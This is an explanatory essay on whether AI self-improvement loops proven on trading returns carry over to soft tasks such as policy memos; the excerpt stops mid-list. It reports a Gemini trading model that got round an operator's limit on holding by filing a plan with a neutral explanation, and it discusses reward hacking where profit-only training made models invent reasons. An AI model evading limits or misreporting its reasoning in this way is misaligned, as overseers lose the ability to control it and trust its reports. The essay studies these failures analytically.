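# Does AI self-improvement proven on financial returns carry over to work that is hard to score?

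## Background: self-improvement loops, clean scores and soft tasks

A self-improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which an AI system proposes a change to itself or its methods, scores the change, and keeps it if it scores better. Researchers pursued the idea long before language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but its user in effect did the scoring. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) recounts that the program relied heavily on the user, who read its output and threw out bad rules by hand.

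Today's self-improvement loops can run unattended wherever a program can mark the work, for instance by checking a proof or running software tests. They have more trouble with policy recommendations and essays, because competent people mark these differently. Financial returns look promising because a trading account shows a gain or a loss without anyone having to judge the work. Some developers treat success in trading as evidence that the same loop will work anywhere.

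### How the loop runs

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is about the smallest working example of a self-improvement loop. The write-up *karpathy/autoresearch* describes an AI agent that edits the script for training a small language model, trains for exactly five minutes, and checks how many bits the new model needs per byte of validation text, where fewer is better. The agent cannot change the code that computes this number. It keeps the edit if the number has fallen; otherwise it reverts the edit and tries something else. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

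*MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate version of the loop to programs that trade Bitcoin. Each round draws a parent program from a stored population, adds a few strong or structurally different programs as inspiration, and gives a language model the code and its past results. The model returns a patch or a complete rewrite. A simulator then runs the new program on minute-by-minute historical prices and scores it by its profit, less an allowance for the program's own effect on prices. The program joins the population, and later rounds build on the best programs in it.

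Neither cycle depends on what the score means. Either would run unchanged if bits per byte were replaced with profit, or profit with an AI judge's mark for an essay. This is why the loop looks general, but it also means the loop will run on a score that measures the wrong thing.

### Weights and scaffold

A loop can store what it learns in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, or in the scaffold (also called a harness), meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower and more stable, with gains spread over many tasks, and scaffold changes as faster and easier to undo. A lesson in the prompt also takes up room every time the model runs, while training puts it into the weights once. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) makes this difference one of its five "laws" of self-improvement.

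Trading research has examples of both. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights frozen. Its agent looks at 20-day price charts of five large American companies and predicts the next five days. Other models then compare the prediction with what the market did, write rules in plain language, log when each rule helped or hurt, and retire the ones that keep failing. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead retrains every weight of an eight-billion-parameter model on the results of its stock picks. *SIA* (2026) combines the two methods by editing the scaffold until the gains level off and then updating the weights. The difference matters for carry-over because a written rule about price charts doesn't help a model write an essay, whereas a change to the weights can affect its work on any later task, for better or worse.

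### Scores, holdouts and transfer

Ground truth is the fact or standard that determines whether an answer is right, and a verifier is a program that checks answers against it. If the question is 17 × 24, the ground truth is 408 and the verifier compares the model's answer with that number. Verifiers make mistakes. One that searches for the digits "408" will reject "four hundred and eight" (a false negative), and a test suite with a gap can pass faulty code (a false positive). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models these as two separate error rates in the training signal.

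A reward model does a similar job when no such fact is available. Developers show people pairs of responses, such as two summaries of one news article, record which summary each person prefers, and train a model to predict the preference. The model can then give any new summary a substitute score, which stands in for ground truth but can diverge from it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, which a verifier scores. Suppose a model tries an algebra problem eight times and gets it right twice. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method, which Sun and colleagues also use with eight attempts per prompt, subtracts the average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, here 0.43. Each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training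 then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the two right attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the other six.

A holdout is data that the developer keeps from the loop and uses only to check the final result. Cui and colleagues let their agent learn from the years 2013 to 2016 and test it on 2017. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that only 60% reported a test on tasks not used for selection. In a random sample that a human reader coded independently, the share was 45%. They also point to a self-play experiment in which the model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while accuracy against a hidden answer key did not change.

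Transfer occurs when training or optimisation on one kind of task improves performance on another. Sun and colleagues trained their model on Chinese shares, tested it on American ones, and report that one version of their method held up better there than the alternatives. This is a limited test of transfer, though, because both markets involve the same kind of decision and the same measure of success.

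### Ill-defined or merely noisy

People may call a task "hard to score" because nobody agrees on what success would be, or because everybody agrees but the evidence of success is faint or slow to arrive. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* separates these problems in its list of properties that make a task easy to train on. "Objective truth" means agreement on what a good solution is, and "low noise" means that the check closely tracks the solution's quality. The list also includes checks that are fast, that can run in large numbers at once, and that rank solutions by degree. One of the essay's examples is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test on a population.

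| Task | Agreed rule for success? | Noise in the evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof in a formal language | Yes: every step must follow | Practically none | Usually short |
| Trading strategy | Yes: profit after costs, adjusted for risk | Heavy | Days for a result, years for a verdict on skill |
| Ten-year policy forecast | Yes, if the wording is precise | One outcome per forecast | Ten years |
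| Essay, or choice of research direction | No | Readers differ | No date settles it |

The proof, the strategy and the forecast all belong to verifiable domains, where a rule or a recorded fact can score the outcome without anyone's judgment. The essay belongs to a soft domain, where competent people disagree about what counts as success or no record settles it. Even in a verifiable domain, feedback can be too slow for a practical self-improvement loop. A hundred successive rounds of feedback on ten-year forecasts would take a thousand years, although a developer can shorten that by making many forecasts at once.

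More observations reduce noise, and waiting solves delay, but neither helps much with scoring the essay. A thousand readers will give a very precise average mark. If half want a bold argument and half want a balanced one, though, that average reflects the mix of readers and doesn't settle which essay is better.

Research direction is a partial exception, because some of it can be benchmarked. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, separates judging a proposed direction from choosing which questions to ask. For judging, one group assembled 1,099 research proposals with soundness scores from conference reviewers, and twelve leading models were too optimistic about them. There is no comparable record for choosing questions. The survey also ranks the signals that self-improvement loops use, with proof checkers at the top, followed by software tests,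 learned judges and the model's own confidence. It observes that demonstrated self-improvement weakens in the same order, but presents this as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

Returns fit awkwardly into such a ranking. Like software test results, they come from outside the model, but they are less repeatable. A strategy won't earn the same return in next month's market, whereas rerunning a test on the same code normally gives the same result. The amount of noise also varies within finance. Kvasiuk and colleagues put executing trades on a given forecast close to the exact end of the scale. Forecasting is at the other end, where a model that explains just 1 to 3% of the variation in returns across assets counts as meaningful.

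### Returns as a score

An account's return is the change in its value divided by its starting value. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, in a contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* follows the account of one model, Anthropic's Claude, through a single Bitcoin trade. The account was worth $10,258.87 when the trade began, a return of 2.59% since the start of the contest. Less than sixteen hours later it was worth $12,295.93, a return of 22.96%.

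The Sharpe ratio sets gains against risk. It divides the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what short-term government debt pays) by the variability of returns, usually per year:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns

A strategy that earns 10 percentage points a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 1. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the ratio would be 0.5.

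Alpha is the return left after subtracting the effects of general market movements and known risk factors. It can also be expressed as a sum of money. Stanford's business school, for example, puts the alpha of mutual fund managers between 1990 and 2020 at $2.8 million a quarter. The correction matters for Claude's account, which had borrowed so heavily that its bets on rising prices were worth nearly eight times its own value. Bitcoin rose 2.7% in those sixteen hours, which with that much borrowing yields a gain of about 20%, the same as the account made. If Bitcoin is used to represent the market, almost no alpha remains. Choosing to bet on a rise at that time may have taken skill, but one trade is not enough evidence to tell.

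Financial returns appeal to developers because other people keep the records, new results arrive constantly, everything is measured in one unit, and a fluent explanation does not turn a loss into a profit. Nof1 chose an exchange where outsiders can confirm every trade, and complained that fixed exam questions soon end up in training data. Its website, quoted by ForkLog, calls markets "perfect" for testing AI. The sceptical post *Zero alpha* lists the same attractions with some irony, including "no possibility of cheating". HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* applies the idea to live currency markets. These contests rank models as they are and contain no self-improvement loop, and Nof1 itself warned that early successes might be luck. Other projects build returns into the loop. *Alpha-R1* (2025) presents its training method as replacing subjective human preferences with market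 performance, and the trading company AlphaFund measures its own self-improvement by the alpha it creates.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* rightly argues that a reported gain counts as capability only if the system cannot rewrite the test, the tasks or the record of results. A live trading account comes close to meeting this condition because the exchange keeps the ledger. A backtest, which simulates trading on past prices, offers less protection because the developers write the simulator, and a loop can overfit to the simulator's assumptions as well as to the prices.

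Even an exact record of returns is weak evidence of skill. Sun and colleagues write the observed return as r = r* + ξ, where r* is the part earned by sound reasoning and ξ is random noise. Only r can be observed. Suppose a strategy is equally likely to have a true Sharpe ratio of 1 (skill) or 0 (no skill), and its annual returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A return 10 points above the risk-free rate in one year is then only 1.65 times as probable with skill as without it, which raises the probability of skill from 50% to 62%. Four years with the same average raise it to 88%, whereas a proof checker can establish whether a proof is correct in one run.

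Markets also change while an agent is learning from them. Cui and colleagues found that the same accumulated experience could make their agent either less accurate than its untrained version or much more accurate, depending on whether the system kept reviewing its rules against results. A profitable strategy tends to become less profitable with use, because trading on a pattern weakens it.

Developers who train on returns know all this, and they rarely use the raw return as the reward. *FinSMART* (2026), which trains a model to judge the sentiment of financial news, uses price moves from the day of publication because next-day moves follow the news much less closely. It rewards a prediction only when two separate market conditions are met. Sun and colleagues report that rewarding profit alone produces models that memorise past winners and invent reasons for buying them. So they have an AI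 judge rate, from 0 to 1, how well the evidence, the reasoning and the decision agree. One of their formulas multiplies a profit by 0.5 plus this rating, and a loss by 2 minus the rating. A 4% gain counts as 6% if the rating is 1 and as 2% if it is 0. *Alpha-R1* emphasises objective feedback but also adds an AI judge. Developers who chose returns to avoid judgment may therefore still rely on it a good deal, and a buyer should find out how much before calling the score clean.

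### The question in exact form

A claim about open-ended work that rests on tests with checkable answers has what the audit by Chen and colleagues calls a scope gap, and it has one even if every reported number is sound. To say how far trading results can close the gap, let G be the finding that a loop raised returns on a holdout, and S the proposition that the loop improves soft work. Bayes' rule gives

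P(S | G) / P(not S | G) = [P(S) / P(not S)] × [P(G | S) / P(G | not S)]

The financial result can change the estimate only through the last bracket. If loops that do nothing for essays succeed on returns just as often as loops that help, the bracket equals 1 and the estimate stays the same, however large the profit. If the loops that do nothing for essays succeed half as often, the bracket equals 2, and someone who began at 20% should move to 33%.

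The transfer ratio measures the size of an improvement, not its probability. It is the gain on a target task from training on a different task, divided by the gain from training on the target itself. If practice on essays raises the marks independent readers give to essays by 10 points, and practice on trading raises them by 2, the ratio is 0.2. A developer who offers profits as proof of a general method should therefore estimate both how much, if at all, the loop's success on returns raises the probability that it improves soft work, and how large that improvement would be.

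## What exactly is supposed to carry over

The claim that a trading loop "will work anywhere" can mean that a model trained to trade will also write better, that the method used to produce it could also produce a writing model, or only that the trading profits could pay for one. Each claim needs its own evidence, and trading profits alone don't show which one a developer is making.

### What a trading loop can improve

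One task in a soft domain is writing a memo that advises a city on whether to charge drivers to enter its centre. A trading loop can improve at least six things, and each would help with the memo only under certain conditions.

| What improves | In trading | What would make it useful for the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model predicts prices better | Training strengthened something the memo also needs, such as weighing evidence |
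| Trading code | A program places orders more cheaply | Part of the code solves a problem that the memo also poses |
| Data feeds | The system gets prices, company filings or news sooner | The memo depends on the same facts |
| Research procedure | The system picks and tests ideas more efficiently | Someone supplies a score for memos |
| Evaluator | The system gets better at telling sound strategies from lucky ones | The evaluator can spot a bad memo without waiting for returns |
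| Capital | The account grows | The developer spends the money on something that improves memos |

It is hardest to tell from outside what has improved when the change is in the model's weights. *AlphaAgentEvo* uses reinforcement learning to train a model that searches for trading signals. The paper's stated reason is that older evolutionary programs learn little from failed attempts, while teams of agents without long-term planning and reflection tend to repeat themselves. If the training makes a model better at planning and at learning from failure, those skills might well help with the memo. But returns would also rise if the training instead taught the model which formulas tend to predict share prices.

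Code carries over less widely. The Bitcoin trading programs that MadEvolve evolves cannot draft a paragraph. Some discoveries do carry over to a closely related task. Bhavsar reports in *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* that about 20 of roughly 700 overnight changes from Karpathy's autoresearch survived. They cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, and they still helped on a model twice as deep. Both models were language models, though, and the measure of success stayed the same.

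A research procedure is more likely to carry over. DeepMind used one learning algorithm, AlphaZero, to master chess, shogi and Go, but it trained a separate network for each game, and the network trained on Go could not play chess. The same algorithm worked for all three because each game has an exact rule for who has won. The memo has no such rule, so a developer with an excellent research procedure would still have to find a way to score memos.

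A loop can also improve the scoring function itself. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* starts from the problem that a search against a fixed score will overfit to whatever that score cannot penalise, so its method searches for a better scoring function alongside better trading signals. A system that rewrites its own scoring function could easily end up confirming its own ideas, so the method restricts the flow of information and isolates the evaluator from the search. A better ability to recognise false success would be very useful outside finance. But later returns can eventually expose a bad scoring function for trades, whereas even an isolated evaluator for memos would reflect somebody's opinion of what a good memo is.

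Capital carries over to anything money can buy, including computing time and expert readers for the memo. These purchases may improve the memo, but money from any source could pay for them, so the improvement would not be evidence that the trading loop has any ability outside trading.

### AlphaFund's self-improving company

The trading company AlphaFund combines most of these improvements in one set of accounts. York Westenhaver, Massey Branscomb and Aidan Grant explain how in its 2026 whitepaper, *Recursive Self-Improvement is a Portfolio Optimization Problem*. In their scheme the thing that improves itself is the whole company. According to a summary by Buteau, they divide it into five channels that compete for money:

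- Investments are the positions the company holds.
- Sensors are its data and feeds.
- Actuators are the things it can do, such as trade a new instrument or send orders through a new venue.
- R&D is the research process that looks for better methods.
- Parameters are the learned weights, rules and beliefs that guide its decisions.

The company tries to put each dollar where it will add most to future returns, after allowing for uncertainty, its own effect on prices, and the tendency of trading advantages to fade. Profits then finance the next round of investment. Improvements in one area can also help another, since better data can improve research and better research can improve the models.

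The forecasts behind these decisions come from a model called an Economic World Model. It predicts what will happen next to the company, its environment and its reward, and it may use only what the company knew at the time of each decision. An ordinary language model was trained on documents from before and after most past events, so it can appear to foresee a crash that was described in its training data. The restriction would be just as useful for forecasting how a congestion charge affects traffic, but it is a rule for honest testing that a city's forecasters could adopt without any trading.

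AlphaFund measures the whole loop with a score called t-RSI:

t-RSI = (expected alpha creation − expected alpha decay) / uncertainty

A positive score means that the company expects to find new advantages faster than its old ones fade. Westenhaver and his co-authors report 9.61 over a three-month horizon, and one of their charts gives 9.39 under a particular path. Because the score divides the expected net gain by uncertainty, a high score means the company is confident that its advantage is growing, but the growth itself may be tiny. A company that expects to create 3 units of alpha and lose 1, with an uncertainty of 0.2, scores 10. So does one that expects to create 0.03 and lose 0.01, with an uncertainty of 0.002.

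A score of 9.61 also implies more confidence about the next three months than any trading company could plausibly have. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the chance that decay outpaces creation would be less than one in a billion billion. The uncertainty term probably leaves out ways in which the company's model of itself could be wrong. Buteau makes a milder version of this point, noting that the score depends on AlphaFund's estimates of decay, trading costs and uncertainty, and that outsiders cannot reproduce it from public information.

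The research channel is the most directly relevant to carry-over. AlphaFund analysed 929 automated research experiments and found that the Sharpe ratio of the best tenth rose by about 0.34 with each tenfold increase in the number of experiments completed. If that trend held, another 0.34 would take about 8,400 more experiments. Buteau objects that progress among the best tenth does not prove that research as a whole is improving at the same rate.

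If the results follow a normal distribution, the average of the best tenth lies about 1.75 standard deviations above the overall average. The best tenth's average would rise by 0.34 if every experiment improved by 0.34. It would rise just as much if the typical experiment didn't improve at all and the standard deviation grew by 0.19, perhaps because the system had started to try wilder ideas. A trading company can benefit from either change, provided that later data confirm the winners, because it can use them and discard the rest. Wilder ideas are much less useful to someone writing a memo, who has no dependable way to tell which of them are good.

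Other reported gains need not involve better reasoning. AlphaFund estimates that ten times as much effective data removes roughly 30% of the reducible forecasting error. It also estimates that each tenfold increase in the range of possible trades, measured on a scale that weights data by the dollars behind it, adds about 0.47 to the Sharpe ratio. A company could achieve both gains without its models becoming more capable.

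Beyond trading, the whitepaper claims that a company able to observe, act, measure the results and reinvest the gains could in principle run the same loop. The company's objective would be growth in shareholders' equity, subject to its survival, so even this wider claim is limited to measurable results. It does not imply that AlphaFund's loop works everywhere, or that a model trained on trades will write a better memo. The whitepaper also describes trading as unusually measurable. Buteau, who considers the extension to other companies speculative, gives the example of a software firm where a better product may affect customer retention only months later, after support and pricing have also had their effects.

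### Why trading might teach something general

Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues (2025) do make the bolder claim in *Generalising from Self-Produced Data*. They argue that a learning system needs only a number that has no upper limit and that the system can influence but cannot game, such as the value of a trading account. This number would serve as both reward and benchmark, with no human assessment, and on this view "a richer model is smarter than a poorer one". Using that as a definition of intelligence assumes what a buyer wants to find out, and it is plainly wrong as a description of traders, whose wealth also depends on luck, starting capital and borrowing.

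In *Markets as the ultimate RL environment*, the blogger JonLuca gives a better reason to expect general skill. A share price combines many people's beliefs about interest rates, regulation, supply chains, management and politics, so a model may have to learn about all of these subjects to predict it well. Much of the text that language models train on explains events afterwards, while a trade requires a prediction beforehand that is specific enough to be proved wrong. JonLuca concludes that a model that understands the world better would matter more than a better hedge fund. In *Financial Markets*, a talk for the trading firm Susquehanna, Nazari (2025) stresses adaptation instead, because markets expose how easily models overfit and reward those that adjust when conditions change.

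Nof1 makes much the same case from its trading contest. On its website, quoted in Blockworks' *ai trades on hyperliquid*, it calls markets "the ultimate test of intelligence" because they are adversarial, open-ended and unpredictable. Nof1 has its models make decisions every few minutes or hours, and argues that at this pace good reasoning tends to show up in results and overtrading in costs. The company is now moving from testing models to building its own. In May 2026 its investor SUI Group announced that Nof1 was developing market models with an architecture meant to improve continually.

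According to the same announcement, Nof1's "core thesis" is that today's frontier models need purpose-built training and infrastructure to trade well. This is a little awkward for the argument that markets test general intelligence, because if they did, models that do well at so much else should trade well without special preparation. If models need that preparation, at least part of what they learn from it is probably specific to trading. Perhaps general models lack some broad ability that only a market can teach, but Nof1 would have to show this by testing its trained models on something other than markets. SUI Group's chairman, Marius Barnett, similarly distinguishes the group's two investments, describing Nof1 as building intelligence for trading and Recursive Superintelligence as working on foundational capabilities.

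Still, some of the habits that trading demands are useful elsewhere. The memo on congestion charges needs a forecast of how far traffic will fall, and a model that has learned to attach sensible probabilities to its predictions should make a better one. The memo also needs a plan that stays coherent over many steps. Some models in Nof1's trial runs failed at this. GPT-5 wrote an exit plan and later could not interpret its own wording. A small Qwen model planned to sell after a gain of 0.5% but set its target price only 0.3% above the purchase price. It noted the inconsistency and kept the position. A self-improvement loop that fixed such failures by updating the model's weights would probably also make the model somewhat better at long tasks in general.

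Nof1's own repairs were much narrower. Several models read the price history backwards until Nof1 listed the oldest prices first. Fees consumed the early profits until Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades. Repairs like these can raise returns a good deal without making a model better at writing memos. A buyer who sees only the profit cannot tell whether it came from such repairs or from better planning.

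Rewarding profit can also reinforce habits that nobody would want in a model writing a memo. In one trial, Nof1 stopped a Gemini model from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model's private reasoning contained complaints about the limit, but it filed a new trading plan with a neutral explanation and went back to holding. If the position had made money, a self-improvement loop that scored only profit would have counted this evasion as a success.

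### Fading signals and unrewarded qualities

Improvement at trading may not carry over to other work if the model is given only market data. Nof1's first-season agents, for example, received prices, volumes and technical indicators but no news. JonLuca's argument depends on a model connecting prices with events in the world, which a model given only market data has little opportunity to do. It may get better at recognising patterns in price series without learning anything about regulation or supply chains.

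Those patterns may not last even within finance. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model how quickly a trading signal loses its value as more investors use AI:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which the signal would fade anyway, and δ is the extra decay from AI adoption, as similar systems crowd into the same trades. At the level of adoption the paper assumes is current, the half-life is 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI. After three years, a quarter of the signal's value remains, whereas with a six-year half-life about 70% would. These figures come from a theoretical model with assumed inputs, but it is plausible that AI adoption speeds up the decay. If a loop's profits come mainly from stored signals, much of what it learned will soon be useless for trading, let alone for anything else.

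Rapid decay also supports the best argument for carry-over. A loop that keeps earning after its old signals stop working must be finding new ones, which may require a general ability to notice when a belief has stopped working. Ten years of profit from a succession of unrelated signals would therefore be better evidence of general skill than the same profit from one durable pattern. It would not be conclusive, because the loop might just be searching quickly and filtering well, still using later returns as the filter.

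Even with better adaptation, profit cannot reward qualities that have no effect on trades. Two models that make the same trades at the same times earn the same return, even if one explains its reasons honestly and the other makes them up. Sun and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained on profit alone. A memo is mostly explanation. The city council needs to know how sure the writer is, whom the charge would hurt, and what a reasonable opponent would say. A model trained on profit might forecast the fall in traffic very well but have had no practice weighing shorter journeys for some residents against higher costs for others.

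### When feedback builds judgment

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on the errors of expert judgment, and Gary Klein studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose quick judgments were often good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must have high validity, meaning stable links between the cues a person can see and what happens next. The person must also have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those links.

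Markets supply plenty of prompt feedback, but Kahneman and Klein put the validity of predictions of individual share prices close to zero, along with that of long-term political forecasts. They don't treat uncertainty itself as the obstacle, since in poker a good move reliably improves a player's chances even when the hand loses. Without such a link between action and outcome, more quick results only give the learner more chances to mistake luck for skill. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Nof1's contest offers a small parallel, in which Qwen 3 routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, with no apparent relation to how well they traded.

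The comparison between people and machines has limits, because algorithms can detect faint regularities and apply them consistently. Kahneman and Klein accept that this can make them better than people where cues are weak. A trading loop with millions of observations may learn real patterns that no human trader could, especially in placing orders, which supports the part of a developer's claim that concerns financial returns.

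The other half is weaker, because expertise can be uneven even within one profession. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. One of their examples is the auditor who is skilled with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less reliable with soft data such as signs of fraud. The auditor brings the same intelligence and training to both tasks. If skill can fail to transfer from one part of an audit to another, a record of profitable trades is weak evidence that a model has learned to advise a city.

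## Checking that the financial gain is real

If a self-improvement loop's profit came from luck or from a flaw in the test, there is no real improvement to carry over to other work. The most common cause of false gains is that the loop tries many things and keeps whatever scored best.

### The best of many worthless strategies

A Sharpe ratio measured over a limited period is only an estimate. For an annual ratio measured over y years, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is about 1/√y. Over one year that is about 1, so a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is zero will have a measured ratio above 1 in about one year out of six.

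Someone who tries ten worthless strategies for a year and reports the best should expect it to show about 1.6. A hundred tries, which is one night's work for Karpathy's autoresearch, bring that to 2.5, and a thousand to about 3.25. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, built a correction on this expected maximum:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N e))]

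N is the number of independent trials, V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577) and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With N = 1,000 and V = 1, the formula gives 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38, or about 3.25.

The Deflated Sharpe Ratio (DSR) then compares the reported ratio with SR₀, where a naive test would compare it with zero:

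DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ SR + (γ₄ − 1) SR² / 4)]

T is the number of returns, SR and SR₀ are ratios per period, and γ₃ and γ₄ are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns. The denominator grows for strategies that usually make small gains and occasionally lose a lot. Suppose a developer reports an annual Sharpe ratio of 3 from 252 trading days with normally distributed returns. If that was the only strategy the developer tried, the DSR is 99.8%. If it was the best of 1,000, the DSR is 40%, far below the usual pass mark of 95%. (The DSR is a confidence level, so 40% does not mean a 40% chance of skill.)

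The correction needs an accurate count of the configurations tried, N. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) complain in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that analysts rarely report this number, so investors can't judge the overfitting. A self-improvement loop makes this easier to fix because it can log every attempt. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports 545 logged trials and only 139 days of test data. That puts SR₀ at 0.26 per day, or more than 4 annualized, and none of the paper's strategies came close to it.

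Correcting for the raw number of programs tried can also be too harsh. Programs that descend from the same parent make similar trades, so a thousand of them may amount to far fewer independent tries. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses an effective number of trials. It also gives a rule of thumb that a search over N strategies needs 2 ln N / (target Sharpe)² years of history. By this rule, a developer needs about 14 years of data to keep the best of 1,000 worthless strategies from showing a Sharpe ratio above 1.

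In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) applied the DSR to a language model that searches for strategies in American shares. The best strategy in 102 recorded trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021, well above the 1.15 from holding the shares. But the search had raised SR₀ to 1.21, and the DSR came to 86%. On data from 2022 to 2025, which the search never used, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18. It returned 4.7% over those four years, while holding the shares returned 40.8%.

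### How long skill takes to show

Even a single strategy that was not selected from many candidates needs a long record to show that its gain is unlikely to be luck. An annual Sharpe ratio of SR, measured over y years, is about SR × √y standard errors from zero, so a ratio of 1 takes four years to reach two standard errors and a ratio of 0.6 takes eleven. Very fast trading can have a much higher Sharpe ratio, and a true ratio of 4 takes only three months.

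Four years is also a low estimate. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 will measure below 1 about half the time, so half of such strategies would fail the test after four years. For five in six to pass, the test would need about nine years.

This explains an awkward result in Gencay's study. Five repeats of a shorter search found strategies of the same type, and all five made money from 2022 to 2025, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70. None passed the DSR test. They may have had a real edge, but the record was too short to show one, and holding the shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same period. Profit on new data isn't enough by itself to show an edge. In another of his tests, a portfolio with random weights made 23% in nine years.

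### MadEvolve's five runs

MadEvolve, the program-evolving loop for Bitcoin trading, is a more favourable case. Kvasiuk and colleagues trained a simple forecasting model on data from 2022 and 2023, had the loop select programs by their profit in 2024, and held out the data from January to 10 October 2025. The loop could edit only marked sections of code, so it could not change the simulator.

Each of the five runs tried between 743 and 1,059 programs. Four of them optimised profit, and all four started from the same baseline:

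| What the loop could change | Sharpe 2024 | Sharpe 2025 | Profit 2024 | Profit 2025 | Share of profit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 4.81 | 3.82 | $83,000 | $47,000 | 57% |
| Size of the desired position | 4.83 | 4.45 | $533,000 | $271,000 | 51% |
| Placing of orders | 6.49 | 5.12 | $2,238,000 | $1,205,000 | 54% |
| Both | 6.51 | 5.11 | $973,000 | $473,000 | 49% |
| Both, plus the forecast's inputs | 8.85 | 5.65 | $1,855,000 | $724,000 | 39% |

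The baseline kept only 57% of its profit in 2025, partly because that period was shorter. The order-placing run kept 54%, so its drop in profit is little sign of overfitting. But the last run raised the Sharpe ratio over the baseline by 4.04 in 2024 and by only 1.83 in 2025. It kept less than half of its improvement in the ratio, while the order-placing run kept about three-quarters.

The remaining run, on the noisiest of the five problems, changed only the forecast's inputs and scored forecasts by accuracy. In the 2025 data, the share of price variation that the model explained doubled from 0.17% to 0.34%, but profit fell from $46,791 to $27,842 when the old trading rules used the new forecast. After the researchers retuned eight settings for each version, the new forecast earned $159,967 and the old one $103,089. The extra profit came with extra risk, though, since both versions had a Sharpe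 ratio of 4.15 and the new one's worst fall from a peak was five times as large. Across the five runs, the loop's gains were more dependable when edits affected the score more directly.

Much of the headline profit also came from trading more. The order-placing program traded about twenty times the baseline's volume in 2024. Kvasiuk and colleagues estimated what the baseline would have earned at the same volume as each evolved program. In 2025, the evolved programs earned 1.2 to 2.9 times that amount. Those gains are still substantial, but much smaller than the 26-fold increase in the table.

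The researchers then ask whether the loop was doing research or p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one looks good by chance. Their main argument against p-hacking is that the gains persisted in 2025. This is good evidence, because programs that had only fitted noise in the 2024 data should have fallen back towards the baseline.

Their statistical test is much weaker. It compares the result with that of a hypothetical p-hacker who makes 335 attempts, each earning the baseline's $82,600 plus or minus about $17,200, and reports the best one, which would be expected to earn about $141,000. The last run earned $1,855,000, which is 103 standard deviations above the baseline. But the test assumes that the p-hacker never increases the size of the trades. By the researchers' own cost model, the baseline strategy would have earned roughly $540,000 at the evolved program's volume, so larger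 trades alone would have put it 27 standard deviations above the baseline.

The Sharpe ratio is a fairer measure because larger trades don't raise it. Over the 2025 test period, the standard error of a single ratio is about 1.1, so the last run's gain of 1.83 is 1.6 standard errors. Part of the error cancels when two strategies trade the same market on the same days, so a paired comparison might give a stronger result. The gain is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than 103 standard deviations.

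The holdout was not kept fully separate from development either. The researchers capped the number of adjustable settings after early programs fitted 2024 well and failed on later data. If that later data came from 2025, the holdout had already influenced the design. They also tried a simpler loop with the coding agent Claude Code. One run raised 2025 profit by 627%, while another with a slightly different prompt raised it by 44%. A developer who shows a buyer only the better run has selected among loops as well as strategies.

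The simulator raises a larger doubt. It fills an order completely whenever the price passes the order's limit, and it combines prices from several exchanges, so nobody could have traded at all of those prices. Even a basic baseline reaches a Sharpe ratio of 3.82, which suggests the simulated market is too easy. Kvasiuk and colleagues accept that the results do not carry over directly to live trading. MadEvolve is decent evidence that a loop can improve programs using a noisy score, but much weaker evidence that the loop can make money.

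### A holdout that opens once

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a loop built to reject false discoveries. A language model proposes trading rules by filling in a fixed form, and ordinary code that the model cannot change accepts or rejects them. The model writes no code, so it cannot exploit the evaluator by programming something unexpected. The system also rejects near-copies of earlier ideas, so a budget of 50 trials tests 50 different ideas.

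The data come in three periods, for discovery, validation and a final holdout. At most three candidates go from discovery to validation. Before anyone can open the holdout, the system writes a permanent receipt, and a crash after that still uses it up. A candidate must pass every gate at each stage. Among other things, it must:

- make money after normal costs and after higher ones;
- have enough trades, spread over enough weeks;
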